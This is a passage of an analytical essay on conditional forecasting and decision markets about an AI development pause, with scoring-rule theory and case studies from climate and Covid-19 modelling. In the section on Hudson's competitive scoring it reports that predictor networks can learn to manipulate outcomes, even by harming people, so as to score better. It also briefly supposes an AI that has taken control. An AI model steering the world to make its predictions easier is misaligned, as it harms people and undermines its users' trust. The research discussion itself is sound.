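Dynomight then proposed a harder version, in which the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. On a 1, the organizer immediately flips the coin with the higher price, and on a 2, the organizer reveals what coin B is. The decision and the reveal are now equally likely to come first. If traders keep coin B on top until the reveal, the organizer will flip it unless the reveal comes first and shows tails, so a contract on B is worth:

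0.59 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.41) ≈ 74 cents

That is still more than coin A's 60 cents. If the decision comes first, the organizer therefore relies on a wrong price and flips the worse coin.

Hanson would add a third option, to wait, and run a new market just before each possible decision. Waiting for the reveal and then flipping the better coin gives heads with a probability of 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%, so traders should prefer waiting to flipping either coin now. This solves the problem if the decision-maker can wait.

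### Bias without a hidden fact

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies fail even when the decision-maker has no secrets. Its example is a proposal to build a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would waste money, but traders might think a market would approve it only if other traders had good news about the economy. They would then pay more for contracts conditional on approval, which would make approval more likely. By the same logic, traders might reject a useful bailout because approving one would signal that a crisis was near. A pause in AI development resembles the bailout, because approving one could also signal danger.

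The new information here is what the other traders know. It should matter less as the decision approaches, because by then traders can infer most of it from the prices. But traders have little incentive to correct a wrong price on the losing option. Someone who thinks "no statue" is too cheap can buy it, but will only get a refund unless they buy enough to change the decision. A rich trader might therefore correct the price, while many small traders might each see no point in trying.

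Evidence from real decisions is scarce. The same essay cites a study of conditional markets at the carmaker Ford, where employees bet on which features would appeal to customers if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than the prices implied. Employees may have reasoned that Ford would only test a feature that had some merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have canceled those bets, so the study is inconclusive.

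Manifold's newsletter reports a success for futarchy, in which traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat one opponent four games to three. Someone choosing at random would win such a series about half the time.

Dynomight is right that a conditional price is not in general an estimate of a policy's effect, and Hanson concedes this for cases where new information arrives between the price and the decision. In formal work that supports this point, Wang and Pfeiffer note that a rule of always choosing the top-priced option does not reliably reward honest forecasts. An organizer can still remove much of the bias, as Hanson says, by controlling the timing and making sure traders are well informed.

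Those remedies suit a board that meets on a fixed date better than a pause in AI development. Governments would probably impose a pause in response to an unscheduled event, and AI companies know things about their unreleased models that traders don't. Letting employees trade would improve the prices, but Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. A government could still get useful prices by announcing, after an incident, what it had learned and when it would decide.

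### Thin trading, long waits and no payout

Even a well-designed market needs traders. The ClearMarket listing for Kalshi's pause contract showed $4 of trading in a day and about $5,000 in total, whereas Drew reports that bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. *Mantic Monday*, a column in Astral Codex Ten, complains that many of the questions worth asking are long-range, conditional or hard to resolve, while traders can get rich betting on sports.

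Refunds make the problem worse. Suppose the pause contract from the example trades at 20 cents when it should trade at 12.7. A trader can bet against catastrophe by paying 80 cents for a contract worth 87.3 cents. But the trade is refunded unless a pause happens, which has only a 22% chance, so the expected profit is 1.6 cents, or 2% of the stake. A savings account that pays 4% a year would earn that in six months. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar difficulty with bets on whether scientific findings will hold up, where traders may ignore studies they think nobody will select for testing.

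*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing the refunds with bets on combinations, such as "pause and catastrophe". In the pause example, that combination would trade at 2.8 cents and all the combinations with a pause would together trade at 22 cents. Dividing 2.8 by 22 gives the same 12.7%. Traders would no longer have their bets canceled, but the price would be just as misleading about causes.

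Long waits also discourage traders, because money in a contract cannot earn a return elsewhere (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). The effect is uneven. If an event has a 20% chance, someone who buys at 18 cents expects to gain 11%, but someone who bets against it at 22 cents has to put up 78 cents and expects to gain only 2.6%. Traders therefore have less reason to correct an unlikely event's price when it is too high than when it is too low, which pushes prices toward 50%. A study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade found this pattern for events far in the future.

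Kalshi and Polymarket, another large exchange, now pay interest on the value of open positions. To test whether this helps, Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. Extending the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of error on average, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in the Intrade data. Paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The result is encouraging for questions that resolve within a few years, though language models may trade more rationally than people do.

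A price of 5 cents on a contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct by 2100 is weak evidence of the actual risk. If the exchange pays no interest and savings accounts pay 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 at the end of the century is worth about 6 cents today. Nobody would pay 95 cents to bet against extinction, even if they thought the risk was far below 5%. Interest would help only if traders trusted the exchange to keep paying it for more than seventy years.

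People who expect extinction have no reason to bet on it either, because they could never collect. This lowers the price while the long wait raises it, and the net effect is unknown. In *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions on Manifold, a reader of Kendiukhov concluded that many of them are really polls weighted by how much play money each person has. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* avoids the problem by canceling all bets if humanity is extinct, but its prices then don't measure how likely survival is.

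A market on a nearer milestone, conditional on no pause, would avoid most of these difficulties. An exchange could ask whether AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers by the end of 2028 if no government or company has stopped frontier training for three months. The question would resolve soon, and the winners would very probably be alive to collect. If a pause is as unlikely as the price in Kalshi's thin market implied, the exchange probably wouldn't have to refund traders. Graders could compare the price with forecasts that assume no pause, though it still wouldn't measure a pause's effect.

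## Forecasts that change whether their own condition holds

Someone who bets on a conditional market about a pause in AI development usually has no influence on whether the pause happens, but a respected forecaster might. If forecasters warn of a catastrophe, a government may respond by pausing development, which could prevent the catastrophe. A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts a reaction that makes it false. A grader who looks only at the outcome will mark the warning down, even if the warning is why the catastrophe didn't happen.

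### A warning that no single number can express

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's paper on conditional forecasts contains a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers introduce social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 50% probability of many cases, and otherwise do nothing. With distancing there will certainly be few cases, and without it there will certainly be many. A forecast of 90% brings about distancing, so the true probability of many cases becomes zero. A forecast of 10% leads policymakers to do nothing, so the true probability becomes 100%. Every other forecast is wrong for one of these two reasons, however much the forecaster knows about the disease.

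A pair of conditional forecasts avoids this problem. The forecaster says that many cases are certain if people don't distance and impossible if they do. The policymakers choose distancing, and few cases follow, which matches the second forecast.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without a pause and 2% with one, and a government will pause if the forecast risk is at least 10%. Any forecast of 10% or more makes the true risk 2%, and any lower forecast makes it 20%. A forecaster who reports 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.052, and one who reports 2% has 0.192. The best available score is 0.026, for reporting exactly 10%, the lowest forecast that triggers the pause, even though the forecaster doesn't believe the risk is 10% with or without a pause.

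The trouble comes from the sharp threshold. If the chance of a pause rose steadily with the forecast, say at five times the forecast figure, one number would be correct:

*F* = 5*F* × 0.02 + (1 − 5*F*) × 0.20, so *F* ≈ 10.5%

Publishing the correct forecast of 10.5% would lead to a pause about half the time. Publishing a false forecast of 20% would make the pause certain and cut the true risk to 2%, leaving people safer than the correct forecast would.

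Boeken and colleagues mention another way to avoid this problem. A team forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland looked only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. That works for next week's cases, but governments would have plenty of time to react to a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100.

### When a correct conditional forecast must exist

Let *F* be the published forecast, *A* the condition and *Y* the outcome. Here do(*F*) means publishing *F*. The central theorem in Boeken and colleagues concerns causal diagrams in which *A* separates *F* from *Y*, written *Y* ⊥ *F* | *A*. In that case:

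P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*)

If the forecast influences the outcome only through the condition, and no hidden cause affects both the condition and the outcome, then once we know whether the condition held, the forecast makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome. P(*Y* | *A*) is then the correct forecast, and publishing it does not change that probability. If either assumption fails, a correct forecast may still exist, but the diagram alone does not guarantee one.

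Both requirements are doubtful for AI risk. An alarming forecast might lead companies to spend more on safety, or researchers to change fields, even if no government imposes a pause. The risk without a pause would then depend on the forecast itself.

A vague condition causes the same problem. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks for predictions about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The predictor can still influence what the professor orders, for instance by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which encourages a cheap choice. Likewise, a "pause" could last three months or three years, and a forecast conditional on a pause might affect how long it lasts.

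Hidden causes are harder to notice. In the pause example from the discussion of markets, a warning incident made both a pause and a catastrophe more likely, and the risk given a pause was 12.7%. Suppose an alarming forecast raises the chance of a pause without an incident from 5% to 50% and changes nothing else. More pauses now happen in calm conditions, so the risk given a pause becomes:

(0.18 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.025) / 0.58 ≈ 6.4%

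The forecast has halved the correct risk estimate given a pause without making any pause safer. The forecaster can avoid this by including the incident in the condition. In that example, the risk is 15% for a pause that follows an incident and 2.5% for one that doesn't, whatever anyone publishes.

### Branches that nobody will ever observe

A conditional forecast can be right about one branch and wrong about another. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every branch that still has some chance of occurring after publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the branches that no longer have any chance of occurring.

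In the epidemic example, the forecaster could have said that, without distancing, the chance of many cases was 30% instead of 100%. The policymakers would still have chosen distancing, and few cases would have followed. The forecast would have been observationally correct even though it was badly wrong about what would have happened without distancing.

If a warning about AI leads to a pause, people will argue over what would have happened without one. Supporters will say that the pause prevented a disaster, and critics will say that there was never any danger. The outcome cannot settle the dispute, because the forecast was about a world without a pause and helped to prevent that world from occurring.

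### How forecasters gain by steering the decision

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that forecasters cannot influence the event. John McCarthy listed this among his assumptions in 1956. When the assumption fails, a forecaster can score better by steering decisions toward whatever is easiest to predict.

A forecaster can sometimes improve their expected Brier score by lying to change which option is chosen, because the score's variance term, *q*(1 − *q*), is largest when the true probability is 50%. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker wants a success and will choose whichever of two options has the higher forecast. Option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker chooses A and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If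 the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, so the false claim is never tested and the forecaster expects a better score of 0.1875.

The direction of the temptation depends on how large the risks are. This table gives the expected Brier scores for a forecaster who is right about the branch that occurs:

| Risk without restraint | Risk with restraint | Score without restraint | Score with restraint |
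|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0.1875 | 0.2400 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.1600 | 0.0196 |
| 3% | 2% | 0.0291 | 0.0196 |

The top row uses the AI Futures Project's worked example of full-speed development and a safety-case regime. A forecaster who believed those figures would get a better score if the government chose full speed, because a likely catastrophe is easier to predict than an uncertain one. They could bring that about by claiming that the safety-case regime carried an 80% risk. (Someone would have to survive to keep the score.)

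When the risks are smaller, the forecaster prefers a pause, and that preference can reward a false forecast. In the bottom row, the honest figures are 3% without a pause and 2% with one. They would not persuade a government that will pause only if doing so cuts the risk by at least five percentage points. A forecaster who instead claims 10% without a pause gets the pause and a better expected score, and the false figure is never tested.

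A market that pays traders for improving on the current forecast gives them a reason to steer the decision toward the option whose forecast they can improve most. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader reports one-third for solar but pretends that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, which the trader considers the worse investment, and the trader expects to improve the Brier score by (2/3 − 1/3)², or 1/9.

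Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved in 2010 that no formula that rewards accuracy equally for good and bad outcomes can ensure both that honesty is the forecaster's best policy and that the decision-maker gets the best option.

Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility result to cases where the decision may respond to the forecast in any way. Proper scores such as the Brier score then cannot guarantee an honest forecast even for the branch that occurs. For example, suppose the risk is 20% without a pause and 3% with one, but the government will pause only if the forecast risk with a pause is below 2%. If the forecaster is honest, the government doesn't pause, and the expected Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). If the forecaster reports 1.9% instead of 3%, the government pauses, and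 the expected score is 0.0292. Misreporting adds about 0.0001 to the expected score, but the pause lowers it by about 0.13.

The three main proposals for avoiding these results change how the decision-maker decides, what the forecaster gets paid for, or how many forecasters compete. Changing only the formula for a single accuracy score would not be enough.

### Leaving the decision partly to chance

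The proposal in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, is to give every option some chance of being the one taken, and to divide the forecaster's score by that chance. If the decision-maker takes an option with probability *φ*, then:

Weighted score = ordinary score / *φ*

An option with a 5% chance therefore counts 1/0.05, or 20 times as much when it comes up. Suppose the government pauses with a 95% probability, and the forecaster honestly reports risks of 2% with a pause and 20% without. The expected score is:

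0.95 × (0.0196 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.16 / 0.05) = 0.1796

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two ordinary scores. The forecaster would expect a score of 0.1796 whatever the chance of a pause, so would gain nothing by changing that chance.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is more likely to pick, they will neglect the others. They have reason to prepare evenly if the assistant might pick any question and gives more weight to the less likely ones.

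Wang and Pfeiffer adapted the method to trading. If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, a contract on it pays $20 instead of $1 when the decision-maker chooses it and the predicted outcome occurs. Traders don't need to know the chances in advance, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

That trust is essential. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method can strictly reward honesty about every option in such a market if the decision-maker excludes one. Making the unwanted options very unlikely also raises the most the organizer might have to pay. At a chance of one in a thousand, the weight is 1,000, and the maximum payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

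For a forecast about a national pause, the government would have to hold a lottery and abide by the result, even if that meant letting development continue while believing that this made catastrophe ten times as likely. Chen and colleagues concede that such a commitment is "possibly noncredible". A forecaster who expects the government to ignore an unwelcome result again cares only about the branch the government prefers.

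When politics rather than a lottery decides whether a pause happens, a prediction market's estimate of its chance, say 10%, is not a sound value for *φ*. A pause is more likely after an incident, which also affects the risk, and the forecast itself may have changed the market's estimate. Boeken and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weights without bias when the true chances are unknown.

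A regulator could use lotteries for smaller decisions. Suppose it has the staff to inspect 20 of 100 AI systems and picks them at random. It could ask forecasters for the probability of a serious security failure in each system with and without an inspection, then score the forecast whose condition held, with a weight of 5 for inspected systems and 1.25 for the others. This would show which forecasters understand how inspections affect security failures, but not which of them are right about extinction.

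Where a decision recurs many times, Boeken and colleagues have a method that needs no lottery. The grader estimates the unavoidable variance and removes it, so an easy branch no longer brings a better score. If a branch has occurred *n* times and the outcome followed in a share *p̂* of them, the estimated error of a forecast *f* is:

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / (*n* − 1)

A first global pause in AI development would provide only one observation, and the formula divides by zero when *n* = 1. The method is better suited to traffic or hospital admissions, which provide many observations.

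### Paying for a good outcome

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask an expert to recommend an action and pay the expert with shares in the result. For example, a company might offer the expert shares at every price from nothing to $1, with each share eventually worth the same amount, somewhere in that range. An expert who expects a share to be worth 70 cents buys every share priced below 70 cents and none priced above. The purchase reveals the expected value, and owning the shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

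A payment method that works whatever the expert believes provably cannot reward any further accuracy in predicting what the recommended action will lead to. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad one has only one possible outcome. Any extra payment for predicting the outcome would tempt the expert to recommend the bad action, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues found that a small accuracy bonus is safe if the decision-maker knows in advance that the options differ in value by more than some minimum. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and the options differ by more than 0.1, a bonus of at most 0.1 can never make it worth recommending the worse one. But a government that asks whether to pause usually doesn't know how much its options differ in value.

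This approach needs no lottery, so it looks promising for a national policy, but it does need an agreed measure of how well things went. If only catastrophe mattered, a share worth 98 cents would imply a 2% risk. But a government also cares about incomes, medical progress and military strength, and the share price would combine them all, so a grader could not recover the risk of catastrophe from it. The grader would also have no figure for the option the expert did not recommend.

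Paying shareholders would also be difficult, because the shares would have to track consequences over decades and would be worthless to everyone after an extinction. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values or their ability to report it honestly. An AI system that had taken control might change either.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, the organizer must not let anyone profit from a bad result. That would rule out ordinary bets on an AI catastrophe, since anyone holding one would gain from recommending a dangerous policy.

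### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson returns to rewarding accuracy but makes forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. For two forecasters and the Brier score, forecaster 1 receives:

(*f*₁ − *x*)² − (*f*₂ − *x*)²

A lower value is again better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected value is (*f*₁ − *q*)² − (*f*₂ − *q*)². The variance cancels out because an easy branch helps both forecasters equally.

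In the example where option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance, suppose the decision-maker believes the more favorable forecast for each. If one forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance while the other honestly says 50%, the decision-maker still chooses A. The liar does worse than the honest forecaster by (0.2 − 0.5)², or 0.09. If the liar instead exaggerates B's chance to 60%, the decision-maker chooses B, and the liar does worse by (0.6 − 0.25)², or about 0.12.

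Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing their report, the decision-maker takes the best option and all forecasts about that option are honest. Being honest about the other options neither raises nor lowers a forecaster's score. Among scoring formulas that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only those that create this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this result.

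Hudson is mainly concerned with AI systems that make predictions. A system trained for accuracy could learn to make the world more predictable, in the worst case by harming people. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks to predict each action's outcome. Networks trained in the ordinary way became accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, and the simulated user stopped benefiting from further training. Networks trained to compete kept improving on both counts. Competition also removed manipulative behavior that a network had already learned.

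The method needs neither a lottery nor an agreed measure of a good outcome, so it comes closest to suiting a national decision. But its proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The competing predictions in Hudson's simulation differed only because random parts of the same network were switched off, while human forecasters disagree about AI for deeper reasons.

Such disagreement can bring back the incentive to steer the decision. Imagine two forecasters who both put the risk with a pause at 2%. One knows that the risk without a pause is 20%, while the other thinks it is 5%. The government averages their forecasts and picks the safer branch. If both are honest, it pauses, and they score equally. But if the better-informed forecaster claims that the risk with a pause is 40%, the averages become 21% with a pause and 12.5% without one, so the government does not pause.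 The better-informed forecaster's 20% then beats the other's 5% by an expected (0.05 − 0.20)², or 0.0225, and the false 40% is never scored because no pause occurs.

A government could prevent this particular trick by believing the lower risk estimate for each branch, since it would then use the rival's 2%. But it would have to promise to believe the most skeptical forecaster every time, and Hudson acknowledges that decision-makers may not be willing to discard information in this way.

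Hudson also considers a decision-maker who always picks an option on which the forecasters disagree. In theory, this rewards honesty about every option, but small errors would make the choice random, and AI forecasters disagree about nearly everything. A more practical variant chooses at random among only the options the decision-maker would accept, which rewards honesty about those options without risking the worst ones. A government could use this variant to choose among three versions of a pause, but not to decide whether to pause if it considers going ahead unacceptable.

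### Forecasters who care about the decision

All these methods assume that forecasters care only about their payment or score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who also want a particular decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

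Boutilier proposes compensating forecasters for what the decision costs them. If a pause would take $50,000 off the value of a forecaster's shares, the organizer pays the forecaster $50,000 if the pause happens, on top of a proper score. The organizer has to know the forecaster's stake. If it knows only a range, the method can limit how much the forecaster gains by misreporting and how much harm the misreporting does, but it cannot ensure honesty.

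Many AI forecasters have such a stake. Employees of AI companies may own shares that a pause would devalue, and the AI 2027 group publishes forecasts while also calling for a pause. This is not evidence that any of them misreport. But nobody can assign a dollar value to a sincere wish to prevent extinction, and no organizer could afford to offset it with payments. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision does not affect the event, as moving a ceremony indoors does not affect the rain, but a pause is meant to change the risk. An organizer can still publish each forecaster's financial interests and policy positions beside the forecasts, so that readers know which way a misreport would probably lean.

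## Climate and epidemic projections graded after their assumptions failed

A scoring rule must be set before forecasters make their forecasts if it is to encourage honest ones. Climate scientists and epidemiologists, however, have had to grade projections that were already public, after assumptions about emissions, vaccines or the virus had turned out wrong. Both fields tried to correct for the conditions that occurred.

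### Warming per unit of forcing

A projection of global warming combines an assumption about future emissions with a model of how the climate responds to them. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tried to grade the climate model separately from the emissions assumption. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017.

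Emissions change the temperature through forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, measured in watts per square meter. A model given too much forcing will project too much warming even if its physics is perfect.

To correct for this, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's temperatures against its forcing. The slope is the warming that the model expects from each extra watt per square meter. They multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to get a figure called the implied transient climate response:

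Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

They then calculated the same figure for the real world, combining five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the forcing that people had actually caused. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two figures included zero.

Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 watts per square meter and projected 0.9°C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1.0 and the planet warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too warm. However, the model and the planet both warmed by 0.6°C per watt per square meter, so a comparison that corrects for forcing shows no error.

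| | As published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observation | 10 | 14 |
| Too high | 4 | 2 |
| Too low | 3 | 1 |
| Average skill score | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The skill score is 1 for a perfect projection and 0 for one that does no better than assuming no change.

The correction made five projections consistent with observations and one, J. M. Mitchell's from 1970, inconsistent. Mitchell had predicted the warming almost exactly because he assumed too little forcing and used a model that responded too strongly to it, and the two errors canceled. The correction cut his skill score from 0.91 to 0.41. Similarly, voiding forecasts whose assumptions failed removes a forecaster's lucky successes along with the excusable misses. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider failed both tests because the physics in their model was incomplete.

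The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections overstates how much the correction helped. Eight skill scores went up, eight went down and one stayed the same. The consistency test also gets easier to pass as uncertainty grows, and dividing by an uncertain forcing usually adds uncertainty. The range around the skill score widened for 13 of the 17 projections. Still, all five projections that became consistent also gained skill, so wider margins alone do not explain their improvement.

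### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen of NASA told the US Senate that global warming had begun. That year his team published projections from a single climate model under three scenarios. Scenario A assumed fast emissions growth, and the team expected it to prove too high. The team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, with almost no increase in forcing after 2000.

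| Scenario | Projected warming per decade | Growth in forcing compared with the real figure | Skill as published | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33°C | 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.28°C | 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.16°C | About 40% too slow | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The warming rates and the forcing for Scenario C are from RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, and start in 1984. The other figures are from Hausfather and colleagues and start in 1988. Observed warming was 0.19 to 0.21°C per decade, depending on the temperature record.

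Scenario B overestimated the warming after publication by about 54%. Since its forcing grew 27% too fast, the excess that remains is roughly:

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The correction removes more than half of the error. The model is still about 21% too warm, but that difference is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

The main mistake in Scenario B's forcing was to assume too much growth in CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, and four years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

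RealClimate also estimated that Scenario B would have projected 0.20 to 0.22°C of warming per decade with the right forcing. It got this range by cutting the trend by 20 to 30%, because it thought the forcing was that much too high. But correcting for an input that is 20 to 30% too high means dividing the trend by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C per decade. The error hardly matters here, because the trends are uncertain by ±0.03°C per decade.

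The choice of forcing estimate matters about as much. Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* uses a different estimate, which puts Scenario B's forcing only 16% too high. Dividing by 1.16 gives 0.24°C. A grader who picks the estimate after seeing the temperatures can make the model look better or worse.

Scenario C came closest to the observed warming, although the drastic cuts it assumed never happened. After correction for forcing, it scores worst of the three, partly because the correction fails when forcing levels off. Oceans take decades to respond fully to past emissions, so temperatures keep rising, and dividing that warming by almost no extra forcing makes the model look far too sensitive. The same model does well under Scenarios A and B, so its physics can't explain the poor score. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, concedes in *How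 good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the right way to correct for forcing is "not totally obvious" and that the method works poorly for Scenario C.

Rescaling is a shortcut that works when the real conditions were fairly close to the assumed ones. When they were very different, someone has to rerun the original model with the real inputs.

### Objections to the climate correction

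The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) accepted that the exercise was valuable but disputed its statistics. He pointed out that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s and that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, also affected the trend. When he removed both effects, the observed warming from 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, which only Scenario C matched. His comparison did not adjust for forcing, but dividing Scenario B's trend by 1.27 to make that adjustment still gives 0.22°C per decade, nearly 50% higher than his figure.

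That is a fair challenge to the model, though McKitrick also found no statistically significant difference between the adjusted and unadjusted trends. The grade depends heavily on which conditions are listed. Volcanoes and El Niño are as much outside a climate modeler's control as CFC policy is, and a grader who decides which of them to remove after comparing the results could reach either verdict.

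McKitrick's other objection was that fitting temperature to forcing gives falsely precise results, because the two series behave differently over time. When he fitted year-to-year changes instead, the error margins were wide enough to include both zero and implausibly high values, and he concluded that the records are too short to estimate the climate's response. But almost any model would pass a test with margins that wide. Hausfather and colleagues also had a physical reason to expect a straight-line relationship between temperature and forcing, at least while forcing changes slowly. McKitrick's result is therefore a good reason to doubt the precision of the corrected scores, but only weak evidence that the models were wrong.

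*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, does not use the implied response. It compares simulated historical warming with the warming that occurred, because nobody can observe the true transient response. It also checks for errors that cancel each other out, as Mitchell's did. For example, it tests whether a model reproduces the difference in warming between the northern and southern hemispheres from 1950 to 1985, when the cooling effect of air pollution was growing fastest.

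### How the Covid-19 hub chose the closest scenario

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began work in December 2020. In nearly every round, its organizers chose two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread, and combined a high and a low value of each into four scenarios. Between four and nine teams ran their own models on each scenario, projecting cases, hospitalizations and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The organizers then merged the results. They published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022.

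In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) identified the scenarios that had come closest to reality and graded the projections for those, without running the models again.

They first excluded every week after an unanticipated variant came to account for more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's vaccination figures with official records and its assumptions about the virus with later research, and kept the closest match or matches. Half of the rounds had one best scenario and half had two. They graded about 31% of the combinations of scenario and week for which they had data.

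Unanticipated variants arrived an average of 22 weeks into the projections, with a median of 16. Howerton and colleagues list the number of usable weeks for five of the affected rounds. These range from 13 to 22, so longer-lasting rounds must have raised the average. The organizers also needed about five weeks to turn finished scenarios into published projections, and they never released one round because Omicron overtook it so quickly.

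The evaluation also checked whether the true value fell between the high and low values. It did for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that the researchers could check, including all eight about the virus and immunity but only six of the 11 about vaccination. Climate scientists were similarly better at the science than at predicting what people would do.

### How accurate the projections were

Howerton and colleagues measured accuracy with the weighted interval score, which penalizes a projection for wide ranges and for missing the outcome. The lower rows of the table show the hub's score divided by that of a simpler alternative, so a figure below 1 means the hub did better.

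| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to a four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

About one outcome in five fell outside the merged projections' 95% intervals, even after the researchers had removed the weeks with the worst assumptions. The expected rate is one in 20, so the paper's abstract is generous in calling the coverage "near target levels". The merged projections were still far better than those of a typical single team, whose 95% intervals contained only about 40% of outcomes.

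The hub's projections were clearly more accurate than assuming that case numbers would stay the same, though not in every round. They were less accurate than a sister project's forecasts made four weeks ahead. Neither comparison is quite fair. The four-week forecasters usually had much more recent data, and their forecasts came too late for anyone planning six months ahead. But the hub made four projections for each period, and Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among them afterward may have biased the results in its favor.

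If the correction worked perfectly, the scenarios with the most realistic assumptions would have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the models did at least as well with less realistic assumptions, so some of their errors must have canceled out.

The hub's worst projections came from two rounds covering the Delta wave of 2021, even though those rounds had bracketed how easily Delta spread. Howerton and colleagues think the projections failed partly because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behavior after a quiet early summer. The scenarios varied neither factor, so the grader's correction, which covered only the conditions the organizers wrote down, did not account for them.

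### What makes a correction legitimate

A grader needs conditions that someone can measure, since any others may pass unchecked. The hub could look up vaccination rates, but it found no good data on how well people followed mask rules and social distancing, so it treated every scenario's assumption about compliance as plausible.

Such grading also requires a model that connects the conditions to the outcome and that someone can rerun or rescale. Choosing the nearest of four scenarios is cruder, because even the nearest may not closely match the actual conditions. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the true inputs might have been a better test.

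Finally, the grader has to choose the correction without looking at the score. Suppose each scenario has an independent 25% chance of landing close to the outcome by luck. A grader who picks the best of four afterward will find a close one 68% of the time. With six scenarios, as in a June 2023 round described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the figure is 82%. The hub's evaluators guarded against this by choosing scenarios based on their inputs, regardless of the projected results.

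Hausfather and colleagues knew the temperatures before they designed their correction, so the results may have influenced them. One of them, Schmidt, also works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model. But they applied one formula to every projection, took their estimates of forcing from earlier research and published their code. The formula lowered as many skill scores as it raised, which would be surprising if they had designed it to excuse the projections' errors.

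### What the correction leaves ungraded

Neither correction measures how good the scenarios were. Most of the older climate projections assumed carbon dioxide concentrations that were too high, some by as much as 40 parts per million. McKitrick argues that since the 1990s only the lowest of the IPCC's scenarios has been realistic, and that researchers misled the public by calling the highest "business as usual". He may be overstating this, but a corrected score cannot be used to test his criticism, because it replaces the assumptions he criticizes.

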